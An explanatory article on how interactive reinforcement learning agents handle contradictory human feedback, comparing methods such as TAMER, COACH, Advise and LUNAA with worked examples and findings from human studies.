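# Contradictory human feedback in learning agents: how it is detected, what it does to learning, and why unambiguous feedback helps

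## How an agent learns from a person's feedback

Human feedback is contradictory when a person praises a learning agent for an action, then blames it for repeating that action in the same situation, so that the two judgements cannot both be right by one fixed standard. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model. The contradiction's effect depends on how the agent turns a person's judgements into behaviour, and researchers have developed several quite different methods for this.

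### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives scores for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. For example, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) asked 28 people to help a robot put objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could measure, and only after lifting the object.

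The *state* is the agent's situation as the agent perceives it. In the version with two boxes, the robot's state consisted of the load on its arm (empty, low or high) and the position of its gripper (at home, at the object, at one box or at the other), which makes twelve states. The state did not include colour, so a blue object and an orange one of the same weight put the robot in the same state, even if a person watching could tell them apart. The *actions* were going to the object, grasping it, going to a particular box and letting go. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *environmental reward* is the score that the task itself gives, here 10 points for an object in the correct box and minus 10 for one in the wrong box.

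Grasping an object earns no points. It only makes points possible later, so an agent that cared about the next score alone would have no reason to grasp anything. Reinforcement learning commonly deals with this through the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), which is the agent's estimate of the long-run return of action a in state s. "Return" means all the reward that follows, with later reward counting for somewhat less. Scherf and colleagues updated these estimates with a standard rule called Q-learning:

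$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that the action led to, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value of any action in s′. The term in brackets is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close at each step (0.1 for this robot), and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count (0.98).

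Suppose all Q-values start at zero. The first time the robot lets go of an object over the correct box and scores 10, the Q-value of letting go there rises to 1, and the second time it rises to 1.9. If the robot then carries a similar object to that box, the Q-value of carrying it there rises by a tenth of 0.98 × 1.9, or about 0.19, even though carrying earned no points itself. Repeated trials gradually raise the Q-values of earlier actions in the same way.

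That takes many trials, and trials on a physical robot are slow and wear it down. Many tasks also have no obvious score to give the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, where it is not clear how to write a formula that turns a robot's sensor readings into a score for how good the egg is. But most people can recognize a good scrambled egg.

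### What a person can tell the agent

Three forms of human input matter for contradictions. In *evaluative feedback*, the person judges an action the agent has already taken, for example by pressing a button marked "good" after the robot drops a mug in the left box. In *action advice*, the person says which action the agent should take, for example by tapping "go to the right box" on a tablet while the robot is holding the mug. In a *comparison*, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, such as two short clips of the robot setting down the mug.

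To give advice, a teacher has to know what the agent should do. Evaluative feedback only requires the teacher to recognise good or bad behaviour, even if they can't explain what was wrong with it. But "bad" doesn't identify which action would have been better, unless there were only two to choose from. Comparing two clips of behaviour is often easier still, but it doesn't show how good either one is, since the person may prefer the second and think both are terrible.

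A computer also needs feedback such as "right" or "wrong" to be turned into numbers. The usual method, as Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Policy Shaping*, is to count "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1 and treat the result as reward. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), the agent most commonly adds this human reward to the environmental reward and learns from the sum. Griffith and colleagues objected that the conversion is ad hoc, and preferred to read "right" as a statement about the policy, meaning that this action is the best one in this state. Designers therefore disagree about what a single "right" means, even when the feedback contains no contradictions.

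### Learning to predict the teacher

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) give the agent no environmental reward, and behaviour counts as correct if and only if the trainer deems it correct. The agent learns to predict the person's feedback and picks the action it predicts the person will rate highest. Each action that draws feedback becomes a training example, with the state and action as input and the person's score as the answer, and the agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to those examples. It does not add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered each action's consequences, so that a person who calls a grasp "good" does so because of what the grasp leads to.

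Learning this way can be very fast. In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines on average in their third game, when the best of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone compared them with cleared 5. Some of the self-taught programs went on to clear thousands of lines, but only after 1,500 games or more. TAMER is fast because it treats the person's feedback as a direct label on the action, which also means that mistaken feedback goes straight into the model. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a fuller account of the method, has the agent skip the update whenever the person gives no feedback, since a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention.

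### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI developers use to fine-tune language models, usually starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible. Meanwhile the system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model then learns to assign rewards that would explain the choices so far. If the predicted rewards over clip A add up to R_A and those over clip B to R_B, the model gives the chance that the person prefers A as

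$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Equal totals give a 50% chance that the person picks A, and the chance grows as A's total rises above the other clip's. Adding 5 to both totals leaves the chance the same, so comparisons can only determine differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. For a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt, and the choice is made by an annotator, someone a developer asks to rate or compare outputs.

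A reward model is useful because it reduces the amount of feedback a person has to give. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The reward model supplies the reward for all the other interactions, based on what it learned from that small sample of judgements, including any mistakes.

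### Two boxes and three judgements

Suppose a robot that learns only from evaluative feedback must put an object in the left box or the right box. It puts the same object in the left box three times. The person says "good" the first two times and "bad" the third.

These judgements count as +1, +1 and −1. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of TAMER in which the agent looks for the prediction with the smallest total squared error. For three judgements of one action in one state, that prediction is their average, (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The robot has never tried the right box, so its estimate for that box is still 0. A learner that only averages therefore rates the left box as mildly good and keeps using it.

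It would hold the same number if the person had been lukewarm and given +0.33 all three times. A lukewarm teacher has a stable opinion, whereas this one slipped, changed their mind, or was talking about something other than the box. The agent can't distinguish these cases using the figure 0.33 alone.

The error can also last. Knox and Stone found that their agents needed no special mechanism for trying new things, because a good trainer keeps punishing an undesired action until its predicted score drops below that of some alternative. If the object belongs on the right, a second "bad" only cancels the two mistaken "goods", bringing the average for the left box down to 0, level with the untried right box. It takes a third "bad" to bring the average below 0.

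Not every learner keeps a plain average. Many move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new judgement, as the Q-learning rule above does, and this gives recent feedback more weight. The fraction turns out to matter a good deal:

| How the learner updates | After "good" | After second "good" | After "bad" | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | Left |
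| Moves 10% of the way | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 | Left |
| Moves 50% of the way | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.13 | Right |

The same three words make the last robot go to the other box. A setting the designer chose before the person said anything determines which of the judgements the robot follows.

Comparisons can also be contradictory. If a person compares the same two clips three times and prefers A twice and B once, the formula above fits best when A's total exceeds B's by about 0.69, which gives A a two-in-three chance. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.78, slightly larger because a little of the disagreement is attributed to carelessness, but still modest.

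### The assumption that the person is correct

Averaging feedback works if a teacher's mistakes are rare and random, because enough feedback will outweigh them. Most early methods made a stronger assumption, that the person's input is correct. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, complained that most such work "implicitly assumes people will correctly communicate feedback as expected by the algorithm". Scherf and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, writing that most interactive methods take human input to be useful and correct, and *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) raises the same objection to an otherwise successful method of learning from evaluative feedback. Even Griffith and colleagues, who set out to handle inconsistent feedback, assumed that the person knows the right answer and that errors arise only between what the person means and what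 the agent receives.

Real teachers depart from this systematically. Thomaz and colleagues had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages, which both the instructions and the algorithm treated as feedback. But 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes no sense as praise for anything the robot had done. They were apparently hinting at what it should pick up next. On average, 69.8% of the messages were also positive, and most people showed this bias in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving well. The researchers suspected that some of this was encouragement. If so, the two "goods" in the box example might deserve less weight than the one "bad", but an average gives them more.

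*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) names teachers' short attention spans and misunderstanding of the task as the problems to solve. Misunderstanding is harder to handle for a learner that averages feedback, because the teacher makes the same error every time the relevant state comes up, and more feedback only confirms it.

Teachers also expect more as the agent improves. Knox and Stone warned in 2008 that human reward therefore changes over time, and they recommended learning methods that favour recent feedback. This is sensible if a new judgement differs from earlier ones because the person's standard has risen, but it gives too much weight to the new judgement if the person pressed the wrong button.

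Some tasks may have no correct answer against which to judge a person's feedback. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot learning where its owners want things put away. They note that a true reward function may not exist when the only standard is a person's taste, and that taste may itself be inconsistent.

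## What counts as a contradiction

The person who said "good", "good" and "bad" about the left box may have contradicted themselves, or may have had a sound reason for each judgement. Two judgements have to meet four conditions to count as a contradiction:

- The state is the same. If heavy mugs belong on the right, then "good" for a light mug in the left box and "bad" for a heavy one are both correct.
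- The action is the same. The robot may lower a mug into the box one time and drop it in from a height the next.
- The standard is the same. Someone who cares about the correct box on Monday and about speed on Tuesday can praise and then blame the same slow, correct delivery.
- The verdicts are incompatible. "Good" and "could be quicker" are different remarks, but both can be true of one delivery.

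Whether two pieces of feedback contradict each other depends on their form. Advising "left" and then "right" is a contradiction only if at most one box is acceptable. Griffith and colleagues note that a person may know several optimal actions for a state, but they assume in their calculations that the person knows only one and means that one. With comparisons, the agent learns little from a person choosing clip A and later clip B if the person finds them about equal and had to pick one.

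The condition about standards is easy to overlook because people rarely say which standard they are using. In *RoboArena* (2025), a project that compares robot policies on real robots, evaluators scored how far each of two policies got with a task and also said which policy they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator either preferred one policy despite giving both the same score, or preferred the policy with the lower score. One evaluator's written comment suggests why: both policies had almost solved the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that moved decisively to the one that got that far by luck after several attempts. A program that treated the score and the preference as answers to the same question would count some of these mismatches as contradictions, even though the evaluator had scored progress and based the preference on how the policy moved.

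### Two meanings of "consistency"

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), a paper on measuring how well annotators agree with themselves, uses three kinds of reliability from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability, or self-consistency, is the extent to which a person gives the same answer when asked about the same item again. A contradiction is a failure of self-consistency. Reproducibility is how much different people agree with each other, which matters when many annotators rate a language model's outputs. Accuracy is how closely the answers match a given standard.

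A person's self-consistency can be measured even when there is no answer key for judging accuracy. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the exercise months later. In every myth, the reader divided the text in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were much the same, but started one step apart. So a person can be consistent on one part of a judgement and inconsistent on another, and the inconsistency need not be random.

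Research on learning agents often uses "consistency" to mean accuracy. Griffith and colleagues use it for C, the probability that a piece of feedback matches the optimal policy. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, define "consistency of feedback" as the degree to which advice is rational in the current state, which also means accuracy. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes C as the probability that trainers give correct feedback, then refers to "this inconsistency in human feedback".

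The two quantities are related, but only loosely. Suppose that each "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C, and that errors are independent. Two judgements of the same action then agree if both are correct or both are mistaken:

$$P(\text{agree}) = C^2 + (1-C)^2$$

If a teacher's binary feedback is correct with probability C and errors are independent, two judgments of the same action in the same state agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². This is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for C = 0.8 and also 0.68 for C = 0.2, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish a teacher who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. Errors also often aren't independent. Someone who mistakenly believes that heavy mugs go on the left will say so every time, so their feedback for that state will be perfectly consistent but always wrong.

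### Slips, changes of mind and hidden differences

A slip, such as pressing the wrong button, produces a real contradiction, because the person's standard has not changed and one of the two judgements is a mistake. Griffith and colleagues assumed this kind of error.

Some feedback seems contradictory only because it arrives late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they want to comment on, and such a robot takes 6 to 24 more actions in that time. If a person praises the robot for moving forward but it has since begun to turn, a simple learner credits the praise to the turn. The robot then records contradictory feedback even though the person was consistent. *GAINS* (2026), which presents a method for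 robots that a person can take over in the middle of a task, lists similar causes of inconsistent interventions: high control frequencies, continuous movement and human fatigue.

A person can change their mind because they learned a fact or because their standard changed. If they learn that a mug they thought was light is heavy, their standard is the same as before, their earlier "good" was an error, and the two judgements really conflict. If they reorganise the kitchen and now want mugs on the right, their standard has changed, and each judgement was right when they made it. The robot should probably follow the newer judgement in both cases.

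When someone changes a label, it is hard to tell whether the cause is growing competence, random noise or a changed worldview, even with far more information than a robot gets. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Many labels changed, and the researchers wanted to know why. Experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences of the influence per dialogue the second time, up from 2.28, while non-experts rose only from 2.45 to 2.51. Agreement between annotators on the techniques barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since there was no answer key, the team couldn't treat a changed label as an improvement. Free-text answers and interviews with some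 of the annotators made growing competence the likelier explanation, but this conclusion is still tentative.

Opposite verdicts can also come from something the person sees and the agent doesn't. An owner who wants blue mugs on the left and orange ones on the right is consistent, but a robot that senses only weight will receive both "good" and "bad" for what it takes to be the same action in the same state. More feedback would only give the robot a better estimate of an average that suits neither kind of mug, so it needs to perceive colour. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a person's feedback but is missing from the learner's data. In its example, users' answers depend on their financial situation, which the system doesn't observe, so it has to produce a single ranking for rich and poor users. Designers can also create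 the problem. Cruz and colleagues warn that dividing a continuous world into discrete states may hide some states from the agent, and that a human trainer may not know how the designer divided it.

### A standard that moves with the learner

Teachers may also judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding) to 50 (praise and treats).

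The dog ignored all of this, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the third and last episode it always took a safe but roundabout route. What varied was the first two episodes, in which some participants saw it walk straight through the green squares, others saw the same roundabout route, and the rest saw the shortest safe route. Participants had also heard beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The researchers then compared the feedback on the first step of the last episode, which was the same step for everyone:

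| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Change in the last episode | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | Improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Roundabout route | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe route | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 |

The 28-point gap between the improving and steady dogs is large, at a little more than one standard deviation of the responses. It shows that people tend to praise or blame the same step depending on what the dog did before. Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment did not observe anyone reversing their own verdict.

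MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this finding, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. They shorten the name to COACH, which is unfortunately also the name of an unrelated algorithm. It treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, Q is the long-run return of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and V is the average return from s if the agent follows π throughout. A positive advantage therefore means that the action is better than what the agent normally does in that state.

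"Actor-critic" algorithms normally have one component that chooses actions and another that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In this one the person takes over the critic's job. After feedback f, the algorithm adjusts θ, the numbers that define the policy, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$$

The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and the absence of feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a), the current probability of the action, compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

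TAMER, which learns to predict the person's score, responds differently to the same words. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, and separately trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one ordinary reward for that, and it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the score the robot already predicted for staying still, so that prediction fell below the one for driving forward. With Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

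It isn't the better algorithm for every teacher. In simulations on a small grid, it learned best when the feedback was the advantage itself, while a simplified TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When the feedback rewarded optimal actions regardless of how the agent usually behaved, TAMER did slightly better.

The dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage reading perfectly either. A dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of about zero, so participants should have been indifferent, but on average they gave it −18.3. The degrading dog should have received the lowest feedback, but its mean was slightly higher than the steady dog's, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is speculation, but participants who had been told to train for speed may have disliked the detour itself and mixed that fixed standard with a comparison.

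### When "good" and then "bad" are both sensible

Suppose a robot is holding a mug and can drop it on the floor, leave it on the table or put it in the correct box. Let these be worth 0, 6 and 10 points in the long run. The table is never the best choice, but it is much better than the floor. The robot's habits change as it learns, and the advantage of leaving the mug on the table changes with them:

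| Stage | Floor | Table | Box | Average return V | Advantage of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.8 | 6 − 0.8 = +5.2 |
| Middle | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5.9 | 6 − 5.9 = +0.1 |
| Late | 5% | 5% | 90% | 9.3 | 6 − 9.3 = −3.3 |

A teacher can sensibly say "good" when the robot first puts the mug safely on the table, say little once that is routine, and say "bad" when the robot later slips back to it. This example follows an argument by MacGlashan and colleagues, who note that animal trainers deliberately reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it afterwards. Praise for the best action also fades. Late in training, the box has an advantage of only 10 − 9.3 = 0.7, because the robot already chooses it nearly every time.

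The early "good" was false if the teacher was judging whether the action was the best one, but both verdicts are true if the teacher was judging whether it was better than what the robot usually does. That second standard stayed the same while the robot's behaviour changed. Two judgements from a teacher who uses it contradict each other only if the robot's habits were about the same on both occasions. A learner that averages the three advantages in the table gets about +0.67 and concludes that leaving mugs on the table is mildly good.

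*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites this idea as a reason not to treat human feedback as an ordinary reward. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback need to be dynamic, because both the person and the agent learn during the interaction, and the person's energy and motivation may change. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) recorded 104 pairs of people playing a teaching game and found that feedback to human learners changes too. Teachers began by describing what to do differently and moved to evaluation as their learners' scores rose, but this was a change in the form of feedback, not a switch from praise to blame.

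### Judging an agent after seeing a better one

A person's standard can shift even if the learner's behaviour hasn't changed. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for *contrast effects*, in which a judgement moves away from the one before it. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk for six randomised trials of 150. Each participant watched two videos of an agent playing an Atari game and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The first video showed a beginner, a moderately skilled agent or an expert, depending on the group. The second always showed a moderately skilled agent.

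In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the moderate agent lower after watching an expert and higher after watching a beginner. The paper gives test statistics but not effect sizes, and converting them shows moderate effects. A randomly chosen person who had just watched the expert would give a lower rating than someone from the comparison group about 63 to 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect. After a beginner, the chance of a higher rating is 66 to 69%. The reported groups total 658 people, fewer than the headline number, after the researchers excluded participants who misunderstood the task.

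The comparison ratings came from the first video the control group saw, so position in the sequence may have influenced the results, but it is unlikely to explain why ratings fell after an expert and rose after a beginner. Showing the game score in Pong seems to have helped. The underrating after an expert shrank to about 55% and was no longer statistically significant, although the overrating after a beginner remained. The effects were also not statistically significant when the target agent was nearly as good as the expert.

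The dog experiment could be partly a contrast effect too, since people who had just watched a bad dog were kinder to a mediocre one. The explanation matters for the learner. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans can use praise for improvement, because it reflects the agent's own progress. But if a rating is harsh only because the person had watched a better agent, the algorithm would wrongly treat it as evidence that the action was worse than usual.

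To estimate the cost for learning, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer who becomes stingier as the agent improves. They multiplied the game's true reward by a factor that started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose, either linearly or exponentially. The factor changed at every new high score, every two million steps, or only once, halfway through training. Agents trained for ten million steps, and these were their average scores over the last million:

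| Game | Full reward | Linear fall, once | Exponential fall, every high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 239.7 |

The paper's largest reported loss, 98%, comes from Breakout when rewards shrank exponentially. With a single linear reduction, the agents did better than with full reward in all four games. The researchers chose these curves to resemble contrast effects and did not fit them to their participants' ratings, so 98% is not an estimate of how much an agent would lose with real trainers. The simulated trainer only shrank rewards and, in Pong, increased penalties. It never turned praise into blame, so the experiment shows that gradual changes in the size of rewards and penalties can ruin learning without any outright contradiction.

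### What to do when no state repeats

A serious objection to the definition is that the same state hardly ever occurs twice outside toy tasks. The simulated table-wiping robot of Cruz and colleagues, a toy task, has 53 possible states. But Griffith and colleagues counted 33,360 in a version of the video game Frogger on a six-by-six grid, and a robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice. If "same state" is taken strictly, such a robot's teacher can't contradict themselves.

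Designers can make states repeat again by grouping similar ones together. Groups that are too broad may treat mugs of different colours as the same, which makes sensible feedback look contradictory. But if the groups are too narrow, real contradictions go unnoticed because states rarely match.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied recordings of 50 people scoring agents in three video games. They used a neural network to turn short clips into lists of numbers, compared clips with similar numbers at least 100 time steps apart, and found near-identical behaviour with very different scores. They attribute this to shifting expectations, so that a person rewards an agent for exploring at first and later penalises it for not heading to the goal. That is plausible, but the clips can't rule out fatigue or lapses of attention, which the paper also mentions. Each clip was also only three images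 long, so an agent entering an empty corner for the first time looks just like one entering it for the tenth, and a person who has been watching would be right to score them differently.

They compared only clips from the same five-second window, assuming that a person's standard stays roughly constant for that long. They also treated scores that differed by less than 5% of the full range as equal. Agents trained on these comparisons outperformed agents trained on the raw scores in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game. Removing either the time window or the margin reduced performance.

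A usable definition counts two pieces of feedback as contradictory if they judge the same action in states that are similar by a stated measure, their verdicts differ by more than a stated margin, and the person's standard and the agent's habits probably did not change in between. The choice of thresholds affects how many contradictions the agent finds. For example, an agent that compares feedback only within five seconds cannot detect that a person changed their mind overnight.

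## Comparing new feedback with the record

When a person says "bad" about an action they praised earlier, the agent can look up its stored feedback for that action and decide how much to trust each judgment. To design such a consistency check, researchers have to choose what the agent stores, which stored items it compares with the new feedback, what number it calculates from them, and how that number changes its next action. Their choices differ considerably, so the same reversal can make one agent switch actions immediately and barely affect another.

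### Counting verdicts

One of the simplest rules comes from Griffith and colleagues, whose algorithm is called Advise. For each action in each state, the agent stores a single number, Δ, which is the number of "good" verdicts minus the number of "bad" ones. If each verdict is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

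This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the action is initially equally likely to be right or wrong, and the agent then receives "good" g times and "bad" b times. If the action is right, every "good" was correct and every "bad" was a mistake, so this feedback has probability C^g(1−C)^b. If the action is wrong, the probability is (1−C)^g C^b. Dividing the first probability by the sum of both gives the probability that the action is right. After common factors cancel, the counts appear only as the difference g − b, which is Δ.

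| Verdicts on the left box | Δ | P(right) if C = 0.8 | P(right) if C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Good, good | 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Good, good, bad | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 good, 8 bad | 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One "bad" after two "goods" lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.80, its value after the first "good". Opposite verdicts cancel, so ten "goods" and ten "bads" leave the agent in the same state as no feedback, and it cannot detect afterwards that the verdicts conflicted.

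If the assumptions hold, keeping only the difference between the counts loses nothing that matters. But the separate counts would help check those assumptions. If the left box is right and C is 0.8, a person would make eight or more mistakes in 18 verdicts less than 2% of the time. An agent that kept both counts could conclude that this person is probably less accurate than 0.8, or that something else is going on. Advise treats the record as two "good" verdicts and calculates a 94% probability that the left box is right.

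The value of C therefore matters a lot, and Advise can't calculate anything until it is set. Advise also uses the same C for every state. In principle the rule works for a teacher who is usually wrong, since with C = 0.2 each "good" counts as evidence against the action. But, as the previous section showed, an agent can't determine whether C is 0.8 or 0.2 from how often a person agrees with themselves.

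Because Advise assumes that the person means a single best action, praise for one box counts against the other, and the weight given to action a is

$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

If the left box has received "good, good, bad" and the right box has received no feedback yet, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. One "good" for the right box would make the two weights equal.

The agent then multiplies these weights by its own estimate, based on environmental reward, of how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose its estimate is 0.3 for the left box and 0.7 for the right. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the left and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the right, so it chooses the left box 63% of the time. If the person says "bad" about the left box once more, the feedback is balanced and the agent relies on its own estimate, choosing the left box 30% of the time.

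Griffith and colleagues designed Advise to handle accidental errors in feedback, and it does this well. After ten "goods", one accidental "bad" makes practically no difference. For the same reason, Advise adapts slowly when someone changes their mind, because old feedback counts as much as new. Someone who praised the left box ten times and has since reorganised the kitchen has to say "bad" ten times just to return the estimate to 50%.

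### Keeping the last ten pieces of advice

Scherf and colleagues objected to using one C for all states, because a person who misunderstands part of a task may still give good advice about the rest. Their algorithm, LUNAA ("learning from unreliable action advice"), estimates trust separately for each state. It uses action advice, such as "left box", instead of verdicts.

For each state, the agent stores the last ten pieces of advice and drops the oldest when an eleventh arrives. It then calculates a consistency factor for the advised action:

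$$c = \max\left(0,\ \frac{N_a/N - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

N is the number of pieces of advice stored for the state, and N_a is the number of those that recommended action a. The factor is 1 if the person always recommended a, and 0 if they recommended it half the time or less.

If the person says A and then B, each has a share of one half and both factors are 0. If they then say A again, A's share is two thirds and its factor is (0.667 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.33, while B's factor is still 0. The first piece of advice about a state has a share of 100%, so it gets a factor of 1 even if it was a guess.

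Now suppose that the person has said A ten times and from then on always says B:

| Number of B's so far | A's share | A's factor | B's share | B's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.4 | 30% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 20% | 0 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |

The agent does not begin to trust B until the person says it a sixth time, and after the fifth it trusts neither A nor B. The switch is faster with a shorter history. If the person had said A only twice, trust in B would reach 0.2 on the third repetition.

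The agent's trust in the advice is the lowest of three numbers: the consistency factor, a measure of how well the advice has worked, and a measure of how certain the person seems. When the person gives advice, the agent rejects it with a probability of at least 1 minus its trust, and follows its own policy instead. So even if the other two numbers are at their maximum, the agent rejects the first five B's every time and the sixth at least 80% of the time. The chance of rejection also has a minimum that rises during training, as the agent becomes more confident in what it has learned from environmental reward.

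When the person is silent, the agent uses a separate tally for each action, which normally rises by 0.1 each time the person advises that action in that state. It follows the action with the highest tally, with a probability no greater than its trust in that action. The tally keeps old advice that the history drops, so after ten A's and six B's, A still has the higher tally, 1.0 to 0.6. But A's consistency factor is 0, so past advice has no influence while the person is silent. B's tally equals A's only after the tenth B, when the agent breaks the tie in favour of the action it trusts more.

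LUNAA therefore adapts eventually when a person changes their mind, which is an advantage over a count that never expires. A mistake does little harm if it follows a long history of correct advice. But if the mistake is the second piece of advice for a state, the agent trusts neither action and needs several more correct pieces to recover.

The rule can also make the agent ignore advice that was correct every time. If both boxes are acceptable and the person sometimes says "left" and sometimes "right", both factors stay near 0. Advise handles this case better because equal praise for both boxes gives them equal weights, and the agent can use either.

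### Letting the newest advice win

In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), the agent stores only one piece of advice per state, and new advice overwrites the old, so it never has contradictory advice for a state on record. When it returns to a state for which it has advice, it follows that advice. Otherwise, it uses what it has learned from environmental reward.

The name comes from comparing advice to a push. After someone says "right", the agent keeps moving right for a set number of steps and stores "right" for any state on the way that has no advice yet. In one simulation, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps needed only "down" and then "right" to complete a small rescue game in ten steps, from the first attempt.

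Krening and Feigh then asked 24 people to train two agents for the rescue game, in which the agent carries an injured person out of a building while avoiding radiation. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice, which overwrites old advice with new, and the other used Policy Shaping, the approach behind Advise. Each person trained both agents in random order and rated them on a scale from 0 to 10. People rated the Newtonian agent as less frustrating, more intelligent, more responsive, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing the task as they intended. It also earned more reward and took less time to train, while the number of instructions people gave did not differ significantly between the two.

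This is decent evidence that people like teaching such an agent, but it doesn't show that overwriting is the reason. People trained one agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the other with comments such as "that's great", which software classified as positive or negative. Telling an agent where to go may be easier than commenting on where it went, regardless of how the agent handles contradictions.

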